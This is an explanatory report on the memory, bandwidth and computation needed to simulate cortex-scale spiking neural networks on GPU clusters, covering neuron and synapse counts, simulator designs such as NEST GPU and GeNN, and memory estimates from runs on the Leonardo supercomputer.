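# Simulating the brain on GPUs: how much memory, bandwidth and computation it takes

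## What is being simulated, and on what kind of machine?

In large-scale brain simulation, a branch of computational neuroscience, researchers write equations for nerve cells, connect millions or billions of these model cells into a network, and have a computer calculate the network's electrical activity moment by moment. Neuroscientists use such models to study how circuits produce perception and memory, and some clinicians hope to test treatments on them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a shift in the field from supercomputers built on ordinary processors to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI systems. The largest simulations, one of which ran on 14,000 GPUs, have about as many model neurons as a human brain has neurons. The amount of computation in such a run, and the hardware needed to do it in real time, depend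 on a few numbers from biology and a few from hardware data sheets.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and between signals it leaks back towards a resting level. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron produces a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. The spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to thousands of contact points, called synapses, and at each one it slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. This effect arrives after a delay of a fraction of a millisecond to tens of milliseconds, mostly because the spike takes time to travel. A simulation therefore has to record each synapse's target, strength and delay. The delivery of one spike across one synapse is called a synaptic event.

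The number of synaptic events per second is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate, so the computation a simulation needs depends a good deal on the assumed rate. Zanichelli and colleagues put the baseline in human cortex and hippocampus at 0.5 to 4 spikes per second. The recordings come largely from patients, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 spikes per second or more during a task. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) measure the speed of their software on a test network that averages about 8 spikes per second. Two simulations of the same size can differ more than tenfold in the number of events they process because of firing rate alone. Golosio and colleagues also roughly estimate that a patch of cortex covering less than a square millimetre of the brain's surface can produce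 a billion synaptic events per second.

Researchers choose how much of a neuron to represent. A point neuron has no spatial shape and describes the whole cell with a few variables. The usual kind, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the membrane as a leaky capacitor that charges with input and resets after each spike. A compartment model divides the cell into electrically connected segments, each with its own equations, so one branch can behave differently from another. Two to five segments may be enough for many purposes, though very detailed models use hundreds or more.

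Plasticity is the change in a synapse's strength caused by activity, and learning depends on it. Brain simulations often omit it. Zanichelli and colleagues, for example, leave long-term plasticity out of both scenarios they use to estimate hardware needs, and they acknowledge that the resulting models could not form new memories.

### How many neurons and synapses

The standard figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. It comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains, which found an average of 86.1 billion with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Goriely (2024) calculates in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that this sample only places the male average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a corresponding interval of 61 to 73 billion. Age, brain weight or laboratory procedure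 might explain the difference, but there are too few data to tell. No identifiable study supports the older figure of 100 billion, which is still common in estimates of the brain's computing power.

Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, answered the criticisms of sample size and method and stood by the figure, although Lent's own group had counted the women's brains. Microscope sampling, a different technique, also gives the figure some support. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (2014) compared the original count with results from sampling four Danish brains and found the two broadly consistent when the cerebellum was excluded. The figure of 86 billion is accurate enough for hardware estimates, because an error of a fifth or a quarter in the neuron count is small compared with the effect of other assumptions, which can change the answer by factors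 of ten or a thousand.

Most authors estimate that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain on which perception, language and planning depend, has 16 to 20 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, gives 16 billion, or 19% of the brain's total, but also lists three studies whose averages were 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion. Within each study, some people had about twice as many cortical neurons as others.

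Nearly all the remaining neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to coordinate movement. It takes up a tenth of the brain's volume but contains about 69 billion neurons, while everything outside the cortex and cerebellum contains fewer than one billion. "Cortex-scale" and "brain-scale" therefore describe very different numbers of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain. Neither a complete model of the human cortex, with less than a fifth of the brain's neurons, nor a model of the cerebellum alone, with four-fifths, would qualify. An animal's total neuron count can also be misleading, because most of the neurons may be in the cerebellum. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the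 African elephant's brain, three times the human number, with 97.5% of them in the cerebellum.

Synapse counts are less certain than neuron counts, and they matter more. A cortical neuron has thousands of synapses, so a simulation that stores each synapse uses far more memory for them than for the neurons. Published totals for the whole human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15). The most precise figure is 164 trillion, give or take 17%, but it covers only the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex. Divided among 16 billion neurons, that is about 10,000 synapses each. The low end of the whole-brain range is too low, since the neocortex alone exceeds it.

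The top of the range, 860 trillion synapses, looks doubtful for a different reason. It comes from multiplying 86 billion neurons by 10,000 synapses each, which treats cerebellar neurons as if they were cortical ones. Most cerebellar neurons are granule cells with only about four inputs each, and comparatively few cerebellar cells receive on the order of 100,000. Even for the cortex alone, estimates differ by a factor of two. Golosio and colleagues describe a network of 35 trillion connections as roughly 10% of the human cortex, which implies a total near 350 trillion. If the total were 164 trillion, the same network would be 21%. It is therefore better to compare networks by synapse count than by percentage of "a human cortex".

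### GPUs and clusters

A GPU contains thousands of simple arithmetic units that work at the same time, with large groups of them carrying out the same instruction on different data. The version of NVIDIA's A100 in the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, for example, has 6,912. This design suits a problem in which the computer solves the same equation for many neurons. The data is stored in separate memory chips in the same package, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and has to move to the arithmetic units and back. HBM is fast but usually much smaller than the host computer's ordinary memory, which is why Golosio and colleagues identify GPU memory as the limiting factor on the size of network their software can run.

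No single GPU can store a cortex-scale network synapse by synapse, so researchers divide the network among many GPUs in a cluster, which is a group of machines joined by an interconnect. The main GPU section of the Leonardo supercomputer has 3,456 machines with four GPUs each, nearly 14,000 GPUs in total. The interconnect usually has very fast links between GPUs in the same machine or rack, and slower links between machines. When a neuron on one GPU has synapses onto neurons on another, its spikes have to cross the interconnect.

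Estimating the hardware needed to simulate a given network requires four quantities. Memory capacity determines whether the network fits. Operations per second, in practice floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), determine how fast the machine can solve the equations. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data move between memory and the arithmetic units. Communication covers how many spikes can pass between GPUs per second and how long they take to arrive. The table compares NVIDIA's listed figures for Rubin, a data-centre GPU now in full production, with those for the older H100, which is still a common unit for counting hardware.

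| Quantity | Rubin | H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 80 GB |
| Operations per second, 32-bit | 130 teraFLOP/s | 67 teraFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Communication with nearby GPUs (NVLink) | 3 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |

A teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, and a terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes. The rates given are peaks, and real programs achieve less. Bandwidth drops steeply when data leave the group of nearby GPUs. Rubin's connection to the wider network carries 0.45 TB/s, both directions combined, about a fortieth of the rate at which the chip can read its own memory. Reading all 288 GB of that memory once takes 15 milliseconds, which is long compared with a spike.

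This report uses the 32-bit figure because the higher rates that GPU makers advertise apply to multiplying large matrices, which is most of what AI models do but only a small part of what a conventional simulator of spiking neurons does. For Rubin, NVIDIA also lists 4 petaFLOP/s (4,000 teraFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic and 50 petaFLOP/s in the 4-bit arithmetic that some AI systems use. Zanichelli and colleagues state their compute requirements in 16-bit operations, so dividing those requirements by the rate for a different precision can give a result that is wrong by a factor of thirty.

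A machine with enough memory can run almost any network, but it may run it slowly, so speed is measured separately. The real-time factor is the computing time divided by the biological time simulated. A factor of 1 means the simulation runs at the same speed as the brain, and a factor of 15 means it runs fifteen times slower. Golosio and colleagues measured a factor of about 15 for a model of 32 areas of macaque visual cortex on 32 GPUs, so simulating ten seconds of brain activity took roughly two and a half minutes. This excludes the time needed to build the network beforehand, which was another 55 seconds.

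The simulation advances in time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the usual choice, so each second of biological time takes 10,000 steps. To run in real time, a cluster would have to finish each step, including any exchange of spikes between GPUs, in 0.1 milliseconds on average.

### Simulation, emulation and "brain-equivalent" hardware

Simulating a brain usually means running a model of one. Zanichelli and colleagues use a narrower definition from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for copying whole brains into software, in which a simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind them, at a chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions,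 it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

By this standard, no one has emulated a human brain. Computing power is one obstacle, and the lack of wiring data is another. An emulation needs the brain's actual wiring, but the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre. So builders of human-scale networks have to generate most of the connections from statistical rules. Such a network is the size of a brain but not a copy of one, and there is no reason to expect it to think or remember.

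A simulation with inaccurate connections can still help estimate hardware needs. The memory and arithmetic a network needs depend mainly on how many neurons and synapses it has, how detailed they are and how often the neurons fire, and much less on whether the connections are right. Communication depends somewhat more on the connections, because real brains have many short-range ones that a good layout could keep on a single GPU. The level of detail is a larger uncertainty. Nobody knows how much biology a faithful emulation requires, so the 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s.

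"Brain-equivalent hardware" can mean hardware that can simulate a brain at a stated level of detail and speed, or hardware that can match a brain's abilities by running any program at all. A language model that translates a paragraph matches a human ability without representing a single biological neuron, and the computation it needs has no fixed relation to the computation needed to simulate a translator's brain. A machine that could run a faithful emulation of a brain in real time would have enough computing power to match that brain's abilities, so the hardware needed for emulation is an upper bound on the hardware those abilities require. But a machine that matches those abilities might not be able to run the emulation. The counts of neurons and synapses are not enough to determine how far below the upper bound the true requirement lies.

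## How does a GPU simulate a network of neurons, step by step?

A simulator of point neurons runs the same loop at every time step. It updates each neuron's voltage, lists the neurons that spiked, looks up their outgoing synapses, adds each synapse's strength to the target neuron's pending input, and exchanges spikes with other GPUs.

The test network that Golosio and colleagues ran on the Leonardo supercomputer provides typical numbers. Each GPU held 225,000 neurons with 11,250 incoming synapses each, about 2.5 billion synapses in all, and the neurons fired about 8 times a second. So about 180 of a GPU's neurons spike in each 0.1-millisecond step (225,000 × 8 × 0.0001), and its synapses deliver about 2 million synaptic events (2.5 billion × 8 × 0.0001). To make most of the loop easier to follow, the description below assumes that the whole network fits on one GPU, until it reaches the exchange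 of spikes.

### Updating the neurons and collecting the spikes

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron follows one equation between spikes:

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R·I

Here V is the membrane voltage, E is the resting voltage, I is the current flowing in from synapses and R is the membrane's resistance. Without input, the gap between V and E shrinks by about 63% in every interval of length τ, the time constant.

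A computer has to turn this into a rule for getting from one time step to the next. If the current stays constant during a step of length h, the equation has an exact solution:

V(t + h) = E + a·(V(t) − E) + (1 − a)·R·I, where a = e^(−h/τ)

The factor a does not change during the simulation, so the program calculates it once at the start. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a is about 0.995. In each step, the neuron's voltage keeps 99.5% of its distance from rest and adds 0.5% of the change that the current would eventually cause. Each update takes only a few multiplications and additions.

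The current needs a similar rule. In a common model, each arriving spike makes the current jump by the strength of its synapse, and the current then decays exponentially:

I(t + h) = b·I(t) + S

where b is another fixed decay factor and S is the sum of the strengths of all synapses whose spikes arrive in that step. Only the sum matters, so the simulator does not need to remember which synapses contributed to it.

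After updating the voltage, the program compares it with the threshold. If the voltage has reached the threshold, the program records a spike, resets the voltage and starts a countdown during which the neuron ignores input. The countdown represents the refractory period, a short pause after each spike in real neurons. In a widely used model of a small patch of cortex, it lasts 2 milliseconds, or 20 steps.

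Knight and Nowotny's simulator, GeNN, carries out these updates by giving each neuron its own thread, a sequence of instructions that the GPU can run alongside thousands of others (*GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, 2018). Neurons do not affect one another within a step, so the threads can run in any order. If the simulator stores the voltages side by side, the GPU can fetch 32 of them in one memory access. Each of the GPU's 6,912 arithmetic units handles about 33 of the 225,000 neurons per step.

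Only one neuron in 1,250 spikes in a given step. When a neuron reaches the threshold, its thread writes the neuron's number to one of several short lists in fast memory on the chip, and the GPU then merges the lists into one. The next part of the loop can process only the roughly 180 neurons on that list.

### Looking up the synapses

The simplest way to store connections is a full grid with a row for every source neuron and a column for every target. For 225,000 neurons, the grid would have about 50 billion cells, 95% of them empty, because each neuron connects to only about 5% of the others. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) contrasts GeNN with libraries built on machine-learning toolkits such as PyTorch, which rely on such grids. GeNN can also use a sparse table, in which each source neuron's row lists only the synapses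 that exist. Each entry identifies the target neuron by number, and matching tables give the synapse's strength and delay. Rows vary in length, so GeNN pads the short ones with blanks.

GeNN assigns one thread to each column of the table. More than 11,000 threads go through the list of spikes together, and for each spike, every thread handles one synapse in that neuron's row. Neighbouring threads read neighbouring entries, which the GPU can combine into a few large memory accesses. Knight and Nowotny acknowledge that this may seem counter-intuitive, but it usually runs much faster than assigning one thread to each spike. With 180 spikes, that approach would leave more than 97% of the arithmetic units idle while each thread worked through 11,250 synapses alone.

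NEST GPU, the simulator that Golosio's group develops, instead stores the connections in one long list, which the GPU sorts before the simulation starts, first by source neuron and then by delay (Golosio, Villamar and colleagues, 2023, *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices*). All of a neuron's outgoing synapses are then next to each other, and an index records where they begin. When the neuron spikes, the simulator launches one thread for each connection due for delivery. The size of the network a GPU can hold depends largely on how many bytes each connection's record takes up.

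### Delay buffers and write collisions

The simulator has to hold each input until the synapse's delay has passed. A common solution is to give every neuron a delay buffer, a ring of slots, one for each future time step up to the longest delay. If a synapse has a delay of 5 steps, the thread handling it adds the synapse's strength to the slot five places ahead of the present one in the target neuron's buffer. At each step, the simulator reads the present slot, which contains the sum S in the equation for the current, then clears it and moves on to the next. After the last slot, it returns to the first.

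Earlier versions of NEST GPU stored spikes at the source neuron instead. In *Fast Simulations of Highly-Connected Spiking Cortical Models Using GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2021), each neuron keeps a queue of its recent spikes and the number of steps since each one. When that number matches the delay of a group of synapses, the simulator delivers the spike to that group. This method stores each spike only once, but the simulator has to check it at every step until the longest delay has passed. The 2025 version uses delay buffers at the targets.

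When thousands of threads write to the delay buffers at once, the effects of some spikes can be lost. To add to a slot, a thread reads the old value, adds the synapse's strength and writes back the result. Suppose a slot contains 5, and one thread has to add 2 while another has to add 3. If both read the 5 before either has written, one writes 7 and the other writes 8. The slot ends up with 7 or 8 instead of 10, and the simulation gives no error message.

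In the example network, each neuron receives an average of nine synaptic events per step, so several threads may well try to write to the same slot. Simulators prevent losses with atomic operations, in which the hardware reads the slot, adds to it and writes the result as one indivisible action. Other threads must wait to change that slot, which takes some time, and the order in which they do so can vary. Because computers round the result of each addition, a different order can change the last digits of the sum, so two runs of the same network may produce different individual spikes.

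GeNN also has a method that avoids collisions. It stores the connections as a grid of single bits and assigns one thread to each target neuron. Each thread checks every spike on the list and adds up its neuron's input in private memory, so no two threads write to the same slot. But in the example network, the threads would have to make 40 million checks per step (225,000 × 180) to find 2 million events. A single bit also can't store a synapse's strength, so GeNN uses this format only where all the synapses in a group have the same strength.

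### Exchanging spikes between GPUs

In a network spread over many GPUs, most of the spikes a GPU delivers come from neurons on other GPUs. The largest network in Golosio and colleagues' 2025 study had 230 million neurons on 1,024 GPUs, and about 184,000 neurons spike in each step. The connections are random, so each neuron's roughly 11,250 outgoing synapses are spread over all the GPUs, about 11 on each. Each GPU therefore processes about 2 million synaptic events per step, from 184,000 spikes with about 11 local synapses each. In a single-GPU network, the same number of events would come from about 180 spikes, each with 11,250 local synapses.

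NEST GPU stores every synapse on the GPU that holds its target neuron. If the source neuron is on another GPU, the target's GPU represents it with a local "image neuron". The image neuron is just a number under which the GPU lists the source neuron's synapses onto local neurons, so it has no voltage and needs no updating. When a spike arrives from the source, the GPU looks up these synapses and fills the delay buffers as it would for a local spike. A spike therefore has to travel to each GPU only once, however many targets the source neuron has there.

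The messages are short because the sending and receiving GPUs keep matching lists of the neurons that have images. In an example from the same paper, neuron 480 on one GPU is at position 127 in the list for a second GPU. When neuron 480 spikes, the first GPU sends the number 127, and the second GPU looks up the image at that position. Both GPUs use the same seed to choose source neurons at random, so they produce identical lists without exchanging data while they build the network.

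NEST GPU can send these messages in two ways. With point-to-point exchange, each GPU prepares a separate packet for every other GPU, containing only the spikes of neurons that have images there. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* (Tiddia, Golosio and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure at the end of each time step. Each GPU's program opens a receiving buffer for every other GPU, starts sending its own packets, and then keeps checking until all the transfers have finished. Point-to-point exchange suits networks with uneven connections. In the paper's model of macaque visual cortex, each GPU holds one brain area and neurons connect more densely within an area than between areas, so many spikes don't have to leave their GPU.

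With collective exchange, all the GPUs in a group share their lists of spikes in one coordinated operation. Every GPU receives every list and ignores spikes from neurons that have no image on it. This is faster than sending many separate messages when all the GPUs have similar amounts to send. It suits the random network on 1,024 GPUs because almost every neuron there has at least one target on every GPU, so each GPU ignores very few spikes. If the same kind of network filled all of Leonardo's nearly 14,000 GPUs, a neuron would have less than one synapse per GPU on average, and about 44% of the spikes a GPU received would have no target there.

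Golosio and colleagues suggest using point-to-point messages for local spikes and collective exchange for long-range ones, because neither method alone fits real cortex perfectly.

A simulator does not always have to exchange spikes between GPUs at every step. No spike can affect another neuron before the shortest delay in the network has passed, so GPUs can store their spikes for that long and then exchange them together. With a shortest delay of 1 millisecond, one exchange could cover ten steps of 0.1 millisecond. CoreNEURON, a simulator for more detailed neurons, works this way (Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues, 2019).

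### Clock-driven neurons, event-driven synapses

The simulator updates every neuron at every step, whether or not anything has happened to it (clock-driven updating), but it updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it (event-driven updating). In the example, spikes reach 2 million of the 2.5 billion synapses in each step. Clock-driven updating of the synapses would therefore require 1,250 times as many synapse updates, nearly all of them unnecessary.

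The neurons could be event-driven as well. The exact solution for the voltage works for a time step of any length, so a simulator could update a neuron only when a spike arrived. But a neuron with 11,250 synapses receives about nine spikes per step, so it would need updating at every step anyway. The balance might be different in the cerebellum, where a granule cell has only about four inputs. If each input fired 8 times a second, the cell would receive a spike only about once every 300 steps. Some software combines the two methods. EDLUT, for example, runs clock-driven calculations on the GPU and event-driven ones on an ordinary processor.

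Clock-driven updating reduces accuracy, because every spike has to fall on a multiple of 0.1 milliseconds. Knight and Nowotny tested the effect of this and other approximations by comparing GeNN with NEST, an established simulator for ordinary processors. They ran NEST in a mode that calculates exact spike times, and compared the neurons' firing rates, the irregularity of their spikes and the correlations between them. The two simulators differed about as much as two NEST runs with different random seeds. This is good evidence that the approximations have little effect on a network's overall statistics, although the individual spikes do not match.

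Synchronizing the threads also limits speed. All the threads must finish one stage of the loop before the next begins. Otherwise, one thread might read a neuron's input while others are still adding to it. Simulators usually ensure this by launching each stage as a separate GPU program, called a "kernel". Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) note in *Constructive community race* that GeNN launches four kernels per step to simulate a standard cortical model. Each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so the launches take at least 10 microseconds per step. Even if the calculations took no time, GeNN could run this model only about ten times faster than real time.

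Plasticity makes event-driven updating harder. Under a common learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on which of its two neurons fired first and how far apart they fired. The synapse may therefore need to change when its target spikes as well as when its source does. Finding all the synapses onto a particular target is slow in a table sorted by source neuron, so GeNN builds another table sorted by target, which doubles the memory needed for those connections. If every synapse in the example network were plastic, the 180 spiking neurons would also trigger changes in about 2 million incoming synapses per step. NEST avoids the extra table by storing the target's spikes until the source next fires, but Knight and Nowotny considered this a poor fit for GPUs, partly because nobody can tell in advance how many spikes a neuron will have to store.

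### The main simulators

Four simulators appear often in work on GPUs, and their developers built them for different purposes.

| Simulator | Built for | How users define a model | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEST GPU | Very large networks of point neurons, with every synapse stored | Python or C++ commands | One GPU up to a whole cluster |
| GeNN | Fast simulation of custom neuron and synapse models | Short pieces of code that GeNN turns into a GPU program | Mainly a single GPU |
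| CoreNEURON | Compartment models of branched neurons | Existing models written for the NEURON simulator | Clusters of ordinary processors or GPUs |
| CARLsim | Biologically detailed networks, including for robotics | C++ or Python | One machine, with one or more GPUs |

NEST GPU is the obvious choice for cortex-scale networks of point neurons. *Towards brain scale simulations using NEST GPU* (Villamar, Tiddia et al., 2025) reports runs on up to 12,000 GPUs at once. NEST GPU builds networks directly from the user's commands, so researchers can change the connections and rerun the model without compiling anything.

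GeNN generates and compiles a new program for each model. This lets users define their own types of neuron and synapse without learning to program a GPU, but it makes changing a model slower. In the 2021 tests by Golosio and colleagues, generating and compiling the program for a cortical model of 77,000 neurons took 70 seconds, while setting up the network afterwards took less than one second. GeNN can also recompute synapses from a random seed whenever a neuron spikes, instead of storing them, which lets a single GPU simulate networks far too large for its memory. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (Li, 2026) presents a newer tool that runs models written for Brian 2, a popular Python-based simulator, on both NVIDIA and Apple GPUs.

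Speed is not a strong reason to prefer either NEST GPU or GeNN. NEST GPU's predecessor was about a third faster than GeNN in the 2021 tests. In later results that Senk and colleagues collected, GeNN ran the same cortical model 3.7 times faster than real time on a newer graphics card, compared with 2.6 times for NEST GPU. However, the two simulations used different kinds of background input.

CoreNEURON spends most of its computation solving equations inside each neuron, and less of it handling spikes. One of the models that Kumbhar and colleagues used to test it represents part of a rat's hippocampus, with about 700 compartments and 460 synapses per neuron, whereas a point neuron in the example network has one voltage and 11,250 synapses. CoreNEURON solves the equations on the GPU, while ordinary processors handle the queue of future spikes and the messages between machines.

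CARLsim was one of the first open-source simulators to use NVIDIA GPUs. Its developers designed it around the Izhikevich neuron, a point neuron with two variables that can reproduce many of the firing patterns of real cells, but it now supports other types. It can also simulate neuromodulation, the effect of chemicals such as dopamine on neural circuits, and *An Integrated Toolbox for Creating Neuromorphic Edge Applications* (2024) connects it to software for controlling robots. *PyCARL* (2020) reports a CARLsim benchmark with 8.6 million neurons on four GPUs, nearly ten times as many as four GPUs held in the Leonardo runs. But the CARLsim network had only about 56 synapses per neuron, 200 times fewer than the Leonardo network, so it had far fewer synapses in total.

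## How much memory does a cortex-scale network need?

Nearly all the memory in a simulation of the cortex goes to synapses. Each GPU in the Leonardo runs held 225,000 neurons and 2.53 billion synapses. A point neuron's voltage, current and parameters fit in about 200 bytes, and a delay buffer that reaches 50 milliseconds ahead adds 500 slots of 4 bytes each. That makes 2.2 kilobytes per neuron, or 0.5 GB for all the neurons on one GPU. The synapses take 30 GB even at 12 bytes each, which is compact by current standards.

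Golosio and colleagues also checked whether the number of synapses per neuron makes a difference of its own. They raised it from 11,250 to as many as 112,500 and reduced the number of neurons, so that each GPU still held the same number of synapses. Memory use stayed about the same, and they concluded that the total number of synapses sets the limit. So the estimate can start from a simple formula:

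memory ≈ number of synapses × bytes per synapse + routing tables

A GPU uses lists called routing tables to find the local targets of spikes from other GPUs. These tables are small only when the cluster is small.

The formula works less well for the cerebellum, where a granule cell has only about four inputs and its own state can take more memory than its synapses. But at 2.2 kilobytes each, the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons need 0.15 petabytes (PB, a million gigabytes), less than a tenth of what the cortex's synapses need.

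### What one synapse takes up

NEST GPU stores six numbers for each connection (Golosio and colleagues, 2023): the source neuron, the target neuron, the strength, the delay, the receptor port (which of the target's types of input the synapse feeds) and the synaptic group. The group number points to a shared set of parameters for a learning rule, and is zero if the synapse never changes. At 4 bytes per number, each connection would take 24 bytes.

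Most of these numbers don't need 4 bytes, because the delay is a whole number of time steps and there are only a few ports and groups. In a design proposal on GitHub, NEST GPU's developers describe two ways to pack the record into fewer 4-byte words.

| Word | 12-byte format | 16-byte format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source and delay | Source |
| 2 | Target, port and group | Delay and port |
| 3 | Strength | Target and group |
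| 4 | (none) | Strength |

The 12-byte format can run short of bits on large clusters, because the source neuron's number and the delay share a 4-byte (32-bit) word. On a single GPU, 18 bits can number 225,000 source neurons, and the other 14 can express delays of more than a second. But NEST GPU also gives each remote source neuron's image a local number. With 230 million neurons on 1,024 GPUs, the source takes 28 bits, leaving 4 for the delay. Those 4 bits can express only 16 different delays, which cover 1.6 milliseconds at 0.1 milliseconds per step. Delays between distant areas of the brain are much longer, so a realistic model of this size would need the 16-byte format.

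Sorting and indexing the connections makes the source number redundant, so the proposal also includes an option to delete it afterwards. In the 12-byte format, this also removes the delay, leaving 8 bytes. The deletion doesn't help a larger network fit, because memory use peaks earlier, while the GPU is creating and sorting the connections. Users also can no longer look up individual connections once the source numbers are deleted.

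Plasticity adds to all these figures. Simple forms of spike-timing-dependent plasticity store their record of recent activity in the neurons, so each synapse stores only its strength. However, GeNN's second table for plastic connections would double the memory per synapse from 12 bytes to 24. A more elaborate rule might also need extra variables in each synapse, such as the time of the last change, at about 4 bytes each. Some designers avoid the second table by choosing a different rule. *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions in Terms of Speed* describes brain-inspired chips whose learning rules depend on the target neuron's voltage when a spike arrives. The target's own spikes then trigger no changes, so the chip never has to search for a neuron's incoming synapses.

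### Checking the figure against real runs

Each of Leonardo's GPUs has 64 GB of memory. Dividing that by 2.53 billion synapses gives about 25 bytes per synapse, which has to cover the records, the routing tables, the neurons and the temporary space for sorting.

The real figure can be lower. In an appendix, Golosio and colleagues report building networks with 3.80 billion synapses on the same type of GPU, which leaves at most 17 bytes per synapse. Records of 16 bytes would leave only about 3 GB for everything else, so those runs seem more likely to have used the more compact format.

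Their model of macaque visual cortex gives an upper and a lower limit on memory per synapse. It has 24.2 billion synapses and ran on 32 GPUs of 16 GB, and later on 8 GPUs of 64 GB. Both setups have 512 GB in total, or 21 bytes per synapse. The model did not fit on a single machine with four 64 GB GPUs, which would have allowed 10.6 bytes per synapse. In practice, a stored, unchanging synapse in this software therefore takes between 11 and 17 bytes, unless the cluster is large.

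The figure of 25 bytes per synapse is still useful for planning. The team chose 2.53 billion synapses per GPU because they estimated that the same model could run on all of Leonardo at that density. Most of the difference between 17 and 25 bytes is memory left free for the routing tables that such a large run requires.

The next table applies these figures to a network of 100 trillion (10^14) synapses, on 80 GB GPUs such as the H100 and on the 288 GB Rubin.

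| Bytes per synapse | Basis | Total memory | 80 GB GPUs | 288 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Compact records and nothing else | 1.2 PB | 15,000 | 4,200 |
| 17 | Densest networks built on a 64 GB GPU | 1.7 PB | 21,000 | 5,900 |
| 25 | Density chosen for a full-Leonardo run | 2.5 PB | 31,000 | 8,700 |

A human cortex has more than a hundred trillion synapses. At 17 bytes per synapse, the number of Rubin GPUs needed rises to about 9,700 for 164 trillion synapses and to about 21,000 for the 350 trillion that Golosio and colleagues' percentages imply. Uncertainty about the number of synapses therefore affects the GPU count more than the choice between a 12-byte and a 16-byte record. These counts are for holding the network in memory, regardless of how fast it runs.

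### Routing tables on large clusters

In their December 2025 study, Golosio and colleagues mainly tested whether networks could keep growing with the cluster. They went from 128 GPUs to 1,024 and kept the number of neurons and synapses on each GPU the same, so the network grew in proportion to the machine. This is called weak scaling. The smallest network had 28.8 million neurons and 0.32 trillion synapses, and the largest had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses. They let the activity settle for half a second of biological time, then timed the simulation of one more biological second.

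The routing tables grew with the cluster. For each image neuron, a GPU needs the source's number on its home GPU, the image's local number, the position of its first synapse and the number of synapses that follow. These four numbers take 4 bytes each, or 16 bytes per image, so 230 million images take 3.7 GB. On all 13,824 of Leonardo's GPUs, the network would have 3.1 billion neurons. If every GPU kept an image of every neuron, the tables on each GPU would take 50 GB, which would not fit in its 64 GB of memory alongside 30 GB or more of synapses.

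NEST GPU offers four settings, called GPU memory levels, that move some or all of these tables to the host computer's ordinary memory.

| Level | Which source neurons get an image | Where the tables are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only those with a target on this GPU | Host memory |
| 1 | All | Host memory |
| 2 (default) | All | GPU memory, except the synapse counts, which the GPU recalculates |
| 3 | All | GPU memory |

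Higher levels are faster because less data moves between the host and the GPU during the simulation, but they leave less room for synapses. Levels 0 and 1 use the same amount of GPU memory on up to 1,024 GPUs, but different amounts on larger clusters, where many neurons have no target on a given GPU.

The computing centre's rules limited runs to 1,024 GPUs, so the team used estimates for larger runs. GPUs do not communicate while they build a network in NEST GPU, so a single machine with four GPUs can build its share of a much larger network as if thousands of other machines were building theirs, and the team could measure the memory used directly. This method can test whether a network fits in memory, but not how fast it would run. Estimated and real network creation times differed by less than 10% where the team had both. Peak memory at levels 2 and 3 was somewhat higher in the real runs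 than in the estimates, and varied by about 1% between GPUs.

By these estimates, only level 0 fits on the full Leonardo supercomputer. It would work on up to 4,096 nodes, more than Leonardo's 3,456, and the resulting network would have 35 trillion synapses. Creating the neurons and connections would take about 50 seconds, and preparing them for simulation would take another 42.

Peak memory at level 0 stops growing at around 3,000 machines. A GPU with 2.53 billion synapses cannot have more than 2.53 billion different source neurons, however large the rest of the network is. But by then the tables take up nearly as much memory as the synapses. On the full Leonardo, each GPU's synapses would come from about 1.7 billion different neurons, an average of 1.5 synapses per source. At 16 bytes per source, the tables would add about 11 bytes per synapse, mostly in host memory.

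Random wiring requires the most images per GPU. Real cortex has many short-range connections, so each GPU needs far fewer images if neighbouring neurons share a GPU. For now, NEST GPU users have to assign neurons to GPUs themselves.

The study's most quoted figure is that the method could reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a European exascale supercomputer (one that can do 10^18 operations per second) at Jülich in Germany. Golosio and colleagues extrapolated this from the Leonardo measurements. The number of synapses is plausible. JUPITER has almost twice as many machines as Leonardo, each with four GPUs, so every GPU would hold roughly 4 billion synapses, only slightly more than the team had already fitted into 64 GB.

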